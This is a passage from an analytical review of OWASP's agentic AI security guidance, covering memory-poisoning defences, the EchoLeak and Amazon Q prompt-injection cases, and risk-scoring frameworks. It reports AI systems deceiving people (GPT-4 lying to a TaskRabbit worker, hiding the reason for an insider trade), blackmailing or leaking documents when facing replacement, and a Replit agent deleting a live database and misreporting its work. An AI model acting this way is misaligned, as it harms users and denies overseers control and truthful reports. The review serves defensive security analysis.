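Trusted conversation has a trust value of 0.7 and untrusted material has 0. Other things being equal, an untrusted memory ranks above a trusted one if its similarity score is higher by more than 0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ, where *w*ₜ and *w*ₛ are the weights for trust and similarity. With the product's default weights (0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity), this threshold is 0.175. The false memories echoed the wording of the questions and scored 0.32 higher on similarity, so the default setting made no measurable difference.

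Weights of 0.45 and 0.35 raise the threshold to 0.544. With these weights, false statements made up 9% of the memories the agent retrieved, down from 20%. Unfortunately, in two further tests the same weights kept out all the harmless material from untrusted sources, even when it held the answer. The table gives the agent's accuracy in all three tests:

| Contents of memory | No trust weighting | Strong trust weighting |
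|---|---|---|
| False statements are the only untrusted material | 30% | 48% |
| Untrusted material is mostly harmless, but never holds the answer | 32% | 70% |
| No attack, but the correct answers come from untrusted sources | 86% | 4% |

The last row is an extreme case, since few real systems would get all their useful information from untrusted sources. But many agents exist to read web pages and incoming email, and strong weighting could make them useless for that. Karunanidhi proposes capping the share of untrusted memories given to the agent at once, but has not tested this. He had a commercial interest in the product, though these results do little to promote it.

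Sunil and colleagues tested a different kind of trust score, which a model assigns to each entry before storage. They ran 101 malicious queries against two versions of their medical-records agent. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries that reached the scoring stage, so nothing entered memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, 54 of them malicious. Every accepted entry received the maximum score, so a later filter based on the same scores would have removed none of them. The design even included a check against the dataset's correct answers, which a working agent wouldn't have.

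### What the defences cost on an ordinary day

Most of an agent's traffic is harmless, so a defence that interferes with normal use may do more damage than the attacks it prevents. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured this damage for four memory defences by testing them without attacks. The tests used five long conversations, with 750 turns and 255 questions in total, and ran each condition three times on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

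| Defence | Share of harmless material blocked | Extra tokens (units of text the model processes) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for suspicious phrases | 0% | 0% |
| Check of the source | 0% | 0% |
| Model looks for anomalies before storage | 0.4% of turns | 1.5% |
| Model judges memories on retrieval | 2.2% of memories | 3.0% |

None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the experiment could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. The retrieval check was more disruptive than the 2.2% figure suggests. It withheld at least one memory from 15% of the questions, and a blind audit of 50 decisions to withhold a memory found a good reason for only two.

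The conversations contained no information about sources, so Bhowmik's software treated everything as coming from the user and the source check had nothing to block. Its zeros therefore don't show that such checks leave useful material alone. Karunanidhi's results show what can happen when useful material comes from somewhere other than the user. The phrase search blocked little useful material because it ignored ordinary text, so it would also miss a plainly worded false statement.

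None of these four studies tests session isolation, validation by several agents, or rollback as a defence. Sunil and colleagues built a form of expiry into their system, which trusts entries less as they age and eventually deletes them. But their GPT-4o-mini run stored nothing that could expire, and they report no deletions from the Gemini run. Karunanidhi restored his poisoned memory to its clean state between experiments, but he could do so only because he had recorded the identifier of every false entry as he added it, whereas a defender would first have to find those entries. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes dedicated work on defences against memory poisoning as limited.

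### False information from other agents

There is less evidence about groups of agents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies that attacked agents and released their code or data. Most involved a single agent, and attacks on groups of agents or on the people who work with them received less attention. The sample excludes studies without public materials, so other work on these attacks may exist, but it suggests that Playbooks 5 and 6 have less experimental support than Playbooks 2 and 3.

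*MemPoison* (2026) comes closest to measuring how false information passes between agents. In tests of ten agents without defences, poisoned memories pushed between 55% and 67% of responses towards the attacker's target. False entries that came from another agent or a tool consistently did more harm than those a user typed in. This comparison covers only the source of an entry, so it provides little evidence of how far a falsehood would travel through a longer chain of agents.

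If the pattern holds more widely, it exposes a limit of Playbook 6. Authentication proves which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. But a legitimate agent that has read a poisoned document will send a false summary with a valid signature. Consensus among several agents could catch the error, but probably not if they all rely on the same document.

### Where the stories about misaligned agents come from

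OWASP's account of misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7) relies partly on three well-known stories. It links to a general blog post about AI deception but gives no source for the individual stories, which differ a lot in what they can prove.

The agent that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA was an early version of GPT-4, which the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was testing before release. OpenAI described the episode in its March 2023 technical report on the model. The model contacted a worker on the website TaskRabbit, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker and the lie were real, but a reader of the guide might not realize that this happened in a safety test rather than in a business.

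The insider-trading story comes from a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In a simulation with no real trades, GPT-4 played a trader at a company and received a tip about a merger. Although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, it often traded on the tip and then hid its reason from its manager.

The drone story comes from a May 2023 conference in London, where Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, described a simulated drone that attacked its operator for interfering with its mission. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. OWASP uses the word "reportedly" but mentions neither the denial nor the correction, both of which were public well before the guide came out. Since no experiment took place, OWASP would have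 done better to leave the story out.

Stronger evidence came four months after the guide, in June 2025, when Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. The models worked as email agents in fictional companies, where they faced replacement or a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans. Models from every developer sometimes chose harmful actions, such as blackmail or leaking confidential documents, with no attacker involved. Anthropic had deliberately built scenarios that left the models few other options, and it knew of no such case in real use, so the results don't measure how common the behaviour is.

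The experiments do bear on the countermeasures for T7. Explicit instructions not to cause such harm made it less frequent but did not eliminate it, which is a reason not to rely on written rules alone. OWASP also recommends requiring a person to confirm high-risk actions. This works whatever causes the model's behavior, provided the reviewer has the time and information to refuse.

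## What incidents and later users show

The Initiative had few incidents to work from in early 2025, but it now keeps a public list of exploits and incidents on GitHub. The Initiative first labelled the cases with T-numbers and later with entries from the Agentic Top 10. The list can show that an attack works on real products, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. The list also depends on what people disclose. A researcher who finds a flaw in a famous product has a strong incentive to publish it, but a company whose agent overpaid some invoices has less reason to disclose it.

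In the blog post that introduced the Agentic Top 10, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a case for six of the ten entries.

| Entry | Case | Who caused it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak: an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data | Security researchers | None |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | Amazon Q: a coding agent shipped with a destructive prompt | An outside attacker | None; the prompt failed |
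| ASI04 Supply chain | GitHub MCP exploit: planted text could steer an agent with access to private code | Security researchers | None |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Auto-GPT: a web page got an early agent to run an attacker's commands | Security researchers | None |
| ASI06 Memory poisoning | Gemini: planted text entered the long-term memory of Google's assistant | A security researcher | None |
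| ASI10 Rogue agents | Replit: a coding agent deleted a live database | No attacker | Data deleted, later recovered |

Four of the six cases are demonstrations by researchers. They are useful evidence because the researchers attacked real software, but TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* goes too far in describing the list as built from "real incidents, not theory". The guide is mostly about attacks, but the only case known to have destroyed anyone's data had no attacker.

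Sotiropoulos's January 2026 slides use illustrative scenarios for the other four entries (ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09). In one, a detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by shutting down parts of the network. Three of these entries concern groups of agents or human trust in agents, where Baek and colleagues also found the fewest experiments. Playbooks 5 and 6 therefore have little evidence from either incidents or experiments.

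### EchoLeak

EchoLeak closely resembles the inbox attack described earlier. Researchers at Aim Security published it in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. The attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions, which take effect when Copilot retrieves the email to answer an employee's question. Copilot then puts confidential data into the web address of an image. When the employee's software tries to load the image, it sends the data to the attacker, without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft knew of no affected customers.

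The attack is a clear example of goal manipulation (T6), and it did not require Copilot to be able to send email or run code. Narrower permissions could have limited the leak, but an assistant that can't read its user's files is not much use. A more direct defence is to control what the assistant can display. OWASP recommends limiting an agent's ability to print links, but its threat table lists this advice under human manipulation (T15), so a team that looked up T6 after reading about EchoLeak would not find it in that entry.

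### Two incidents, several labels

In July 2025, an attacker inserted a malicious prompt into the public code repository of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The prompt instructed the agent to wipe the user's system to a "near-factory state". Amazon unknowingly published it in version 1.84.0. According to OWASP, the release affected thousands of developers before anyone caught it, but the prompt did not run as intended.

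Version 1.1 of the guide lists this case under supply chain (T17). In the same month, Sotiropoulos and colleagues listed it under tool misuse (ASI02), even though the Agentic Top 10 has its own supply-chain entry. Both labels are defensible, because the attacker got in through the supply chain and the damage would have come from the agent's ordinary ability to delete files. A team that reads only one of the entries could miss one of two fixes: reviewing code contributions, which could have kept the prompt out, and restricting deletion commands, which would have limited the damage if it got in.

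The labels for the Replit incident are harder to reconcile, partly because the accounts differ. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. In version 1.1, OWASP says the agent hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results. Sotiropoulos says the agent invented a maintenance task for itself and then gave misleading answers about the deletion.

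The guide's supply-chain label (T17) fits poorly because the incident involved no tampering. The blog post classifies it under rogue agents (ASI10), but Sotiropoulos's one-line definition of that entry covers "compromised or malicious agents", and this agent was apparently neither. Misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7) fits better because it doesn't require an attacker.

AIVSS, OWASP's separate project for scoring risks, offers a more practical reading. It treats a rogue agent as the result of failures in access control, traceability and goal enforcement, not as a vulnerability in itself. On this view, the main question about Replit is why a coding agent could delete a live database during a freeze, which an engineer can answer without deciding whether the agent lied.

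AIVSS also cites a December 2025 report in The Register that Google's coding tool Antigravity had wiped a user's entire drive, and lists the incident under tool misuse. OWASP's documents therefore list accidental deletion by a coding agent under supply chain, rogue agents and tool misuse, so a count of incidents by category would differ from one document to another.

### From seventeen threats to ten risks

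OWASP (2025) published the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* on 9 December 2025, after more than 100 experts had worked on it. According to Sotiropoulos, the aims included focusing readers on ten risks, adding evidence from real incidents and connecting the Initiative's work to other standards. The public consultation included NIST, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Airbus and JPMorgan. OWASP (2025) included the guide among the supporting resources when it announced the launch, and the list did not replace it.

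The table matches the two lists by comparing their definitions, so the pairings are approximate.

| Agentic Top 10 | Closest threats in the guide | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | T6 | Little |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | T2 | Little |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | T3, T9, part of T14 | Combines permissions and identity |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | T17, part of T16 | Stresses components that the agent loads as it runs |
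| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | T11 | Little |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | T1 | Explicitly includes searchable document collections |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | T12, part of T16 | Stresses missing encryption and authentication |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | T5 | Covers any fault that spreads, not only false information |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | T15, part of T10 | Stresses persuasion over the volume of requests |
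| ASI10 Rogue agents | T13, part of T7 | Combines compromised and misaligned agents |

Some of the mergers are improvements. ASI03 combines identity and permissions, which attackers often exploit together. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant hands a task to a less privileged agent and accidentally passes on its powerful GitHub credentials. An attacker then asks the second agent to delete a private repository. ASI08 also avoids the guide's odd use of "attack" for a hallucination that spreads by itself.

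ASI10 is less successful because it combines compromised and misaligned agents, which need different remedies. Operators can isolate a compromised agent and replace it with a clean copy, but a clean copy of a misaligned agent may do the same thing again.

Resource overload (T4) and untraceability (T8) have no entries of their own. Omitting T8 from a list of leading risks makes some sense, since poor records mostly make other failures harder to investigate, but AIVSS includes untraceability among its ten core risks.

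### How much the order means

The Agentic Top 10 puts goal hijacking first and tool misuse second, but neither the blog post nor the slides explain how the Initiative ordered the ten entries. OWASP's other rankings differ. Expert contributors surveyed by OWASP for AIVSS in December 2025 rated access control violations as the most severe risk, followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation. AIVSS's own list, supposedly in descending order of expert-assessed severity, starts with tool misuse and puts goal manipulation last.

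The experts also rated the risks fairly similarly. The highest and lowest average ratings differed by only 31% of the possible range, so a team shouldn't give much weight to whether a risk ranks second or sixth.

Sotiropoulos offers a more useful way to prioritise with a chart that matches entries to types of agent. For a built-in assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, he highlights goal hijacking, memory poisoning and misplaced trust. For coding tools such as Replit, he drops memory poisoning and adds tool misuse, code execution and rogue agents. This gives a team a much shorter list than the guide's decision path usually does.

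However, the chart's low ratings are easy to misread, because a simple system can still cause a serious loss if it has access to something valuable. Sotiropoulos rates the complexity of the risk as low for Copilot and low to medium for coding tools, the kinds of product involved in EchoLeak and the Replit deletion.

### A severity score for agents

AIVSS is OWASP's attempt to supply the severity ratings that the guide lacks. Version 0.8 starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale from 0 to 10 for software flaws. It then raises the score according to what the agent can do:

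increase = (10 − *C*) × (*F* / 10) × *E*

final score = (*C* + increase) × *M*

- *C* is the flaw's CVSS score.
- *F* is the total for ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, access to tools and lasting memory. Each feature counts as 0, 0.5 or 1.
- *E* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical.
- *M* is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

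Suppose an expense agent has a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, a feature total of 6 and no effective defences, and someone has demonstrated an exploit. The increase is 5 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 2.91, giving a final score of 7.9, which is high. If the team cuts the agent's powers enough to reduce the feature total to 2, the score falls to 6.0, which is medium, even though the flaw is still there. OWASP likewise recommends restricting the agent rather than concentrating on patching the flaw when the increase is larger than the original score.

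OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, but the formula can produce a lower score because it multiplies the whole result by *M*. A flaw with the maximum score of 10, under active attack, drops to 6.7 (medium) if the assessor judges the defences to be strong, which sets *M* to 0.67. OWASP says that this value is provisional and came from consensus among the designers, not from data. The formula also gives all ten features equal weight, so taking instructions in ordinary language counts as much as acting without human approval.

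OWASP warns users against averaging scores or treating small differences within a severity band as meaningful. The warning is sensible because the inputs are largely matters of judgement.

AIVSS scores a particular flaw in a particular system, so it does not assign a fixed severity to each threat in the guide. Its categories also differ from those in both of the Initiative's lists. OWASP maps AIVSS to the Agentic Top 10 but not to the T-numbers, so a team that began with the guide has to do some of the mapping itself.

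### Applying the list to a particular system

In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) call the guide and similar resources valuable, but make the related criticism that these mainly describe classes of problems. A company therefore still has to work out how a threat could reach its own assets and which defences matter most to its business.

In their method, the analyst maps the system, asks its owners how bad various losses would be, and works backwards from each loss to draw an "attack tree" of the steps that could lead to it. OWASP's guide is one of the catalogues the analyst consults to fill in the tree.

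They tried this on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In their scenario, a software developer uses it to answer customers' emails, and a malicious customer tries to steal other customers' records by sending it hidden instructions. The attacker has to take control of the agent's behaviour and get the data out. The analyst rates the likelihood of each step from 1 to 3, based on the easiest available route. Since the attacker needs both, the lower rating becomes the overall likelihood, which the analyst multiplies by the impact, also rated from 1 to 3.

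| Defences | Taking control | Getting data out | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Sandbox without network access | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Sandbox, approved email recipients only, and filtering of links | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The sandbox blocks one route, but the agent can still send the data by email or hide it in the address of an image, much as in EchoLeak. The risk falls only once the developer closes those routes too. The rating for taking control stays at 3 throughout, because the agent has to read customers' emails to do its job.

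These ratings are expert judgements, not measured probabilities. Unlike the playbooks, though, the example shows that a sound defence may achieve nothing while attackers have another route, so a team could follow much of Playbook 3 and be no safer from this attack.

Van hamme and colleagues also apply the method to accidents. In one scenario, the developer makes a routine request and the agent writes a faulty database command that corrupts customers' bookings. Giving the agent read-only access reduces the risk from 6 to 3. The same measure would have prevented the Replit deletion. However, coding agents often need to change a database, and in those cases they should work on a test copy.

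The guide's advice to choose a suitable threat-modelling method partly addresses this criticism, and MATRA is one such method. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to teams that answer the six questions without also using such a method.

### Citation and adoption

The Initiative says large companies use its work, but its examples concern several different documents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft's account of how agents fail refers to "Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations". NVIDIA's security framework draws on the Initiative's separate threat-modelling guide, and GoDaddy implemented a proposal for naming agents. The NVIDIA and GoDaddy examples don't show that either company adopted the fifteen threats.

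They also write that products and cloud providers, including Microsoft and AWS, "reference or embed" the guide. That could mean anything from citing it in a bibliography to building a product that tests for each threat. The post doesn't name the products or specify whether they reference the guide or embed it. Microsoft and AWS employees also sit on the Initiative's review board, so their companies' interest is not entirely independent.

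Links from other frameworks are easier to verify. The AI Governance Framework from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, links to six entries of the Agentic Top 10. It omits tool misuse and privilege abuse, although both seem relevant to a bank. The links show that people who write guidance for banks know the list, but they don't show that any bank has changed an agent because of it.

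Researchers have used the guide mainly to organise other material. Metin and colleagues used its decision path this way, and Van hamme and colleagues used its list of threats. The guide gave both studies a shared vocabulary, but neither tested whether teams that use the guide build safer agents.

### How it compares with other frameworks

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compares 16 security and governance frameworks. The researchers wrote a technical description of multi-agent systems in 86 chapters, then used a generative AI model to search the description for threats that don't arise in the same way with a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A certified specialist in agents reviewed them, and the researchers organised the risks into 193 items in nine categories. They then scored each framework's coverage of each item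 on a three-point scale.

The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative came first, with 65.3%. It did best on system design, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office led on development and operation. That fits the guide's purpose, since threat modelling is most useful before a team has built the system.

The 65.3% probably overstates OWASP's coverage. The reported averages suggest a scale from 1 to 3, on which a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%. If covering nothing scored zero, OWASP would score about 48%. This would also explain how Nguyen and colleagues can report 65.3% and still conclude that no framework covers most of any category.

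First place is also less impressive than it sounds, because several competitors, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, cover AI in general rather than agents specifically. The score is for the Initiative, so it doesn't show how much the February 2025 guide contributed.

Across all 16 frameworks, coverage was weakest for non-determinism (an average of 1.23) and data leakage (1.34). Non-determinism means that an agent can behave differently when given the same input. This makes security testing less reliable, because an agent that refuses a malicious request in a test may accept it the next day. None of OWASP's seventeen threats specifically covers non-determinism, although the MAESTRO playbook's unofficial T16, "model inconsistency", does.

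Nguyen and colleagues also describe weaknesses in human approval that OWASP's scenarios for T10 don't include. In some systems, a request goes ahead automatically if nobody answers in time. An attacker can submit a request on a Friday evening with a two-hour limit, and the agent will have acted before anyone returns on Monday. Reducing the number of requests, as Playbook 5 recommends, wouldn't help, because the reviewer still wouldn't see this one in time. The fix is to reject any request that nobody answers in time.
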